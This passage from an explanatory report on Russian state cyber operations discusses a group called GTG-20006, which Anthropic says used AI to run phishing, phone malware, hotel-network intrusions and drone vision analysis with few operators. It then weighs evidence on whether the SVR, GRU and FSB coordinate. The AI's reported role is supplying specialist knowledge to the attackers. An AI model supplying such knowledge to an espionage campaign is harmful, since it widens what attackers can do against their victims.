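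AI may have allowed GTG-20006 to operate with fewer people, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic argues that campaigns like this one would previously have needed teams of operators. It gives a handle for only one operator, JackPoterz, and does not estimate the group's size. The hackers' hotel control panel had accounts for several users. A small team is plausible, but a large team that used AI to do more work would have left much the same evidence.

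GTG-20006's campaign stands out for the variety of work that one group kept going, from phishing and phone malware to work on hotel networks and the analysis of a drone's vision system. Each job needs different knowledge, and a model can supply some of it to people who would otherwise have to find a specialist. The campaign was not exceptional in the number of people it reached, since the GRU's hackers affected thousands of routers with a simple change of settings.

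### Did the services coordinate?

No published source shows that the SVR coordinated GTG-20006's campaign with the GRU or the FSB. In 2025 ESET found what it called a rare instance of cooperation between two other Russian groups, but both belong to the FSB. Gamaredon, the group most active against Ukraine, was installing one of Turla's backdoors on selected victims' computers.

In 2025 ESET confirmed that a group called UAC-0099 had broken into Ukrainian organisations and then handed suitable victims to Sandworm. This is good evidence that one team can obtain access for another. It does not establish cooperation between services, because ESET does not say which service, if any, UAC-0099 works for. Shared work by the FSB and GRU in Poland would be a clearer example, but it is only a possible explanation for two conflicting attributions.

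Similar methods are weaker evidence of coordination. Thrive called the GRU's and FSB's router campaigns "distinct but complementary" and saw them as parts of one sustained Russian effort. But the two services may have chosen routers independently, because so many are old and badly protected. The EU describes a Russian "cyber ecosystem" that includes intelligence services, criminals, activists and companies that help the state, but it does not say that the services plan their operations together.

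Services that do not coordinate may still target the same victim. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer could have had the SVR's hackers in its email and the GRU's in its network at the same time, each unaware of the other. If the company found and removed one group, the other might still be there.
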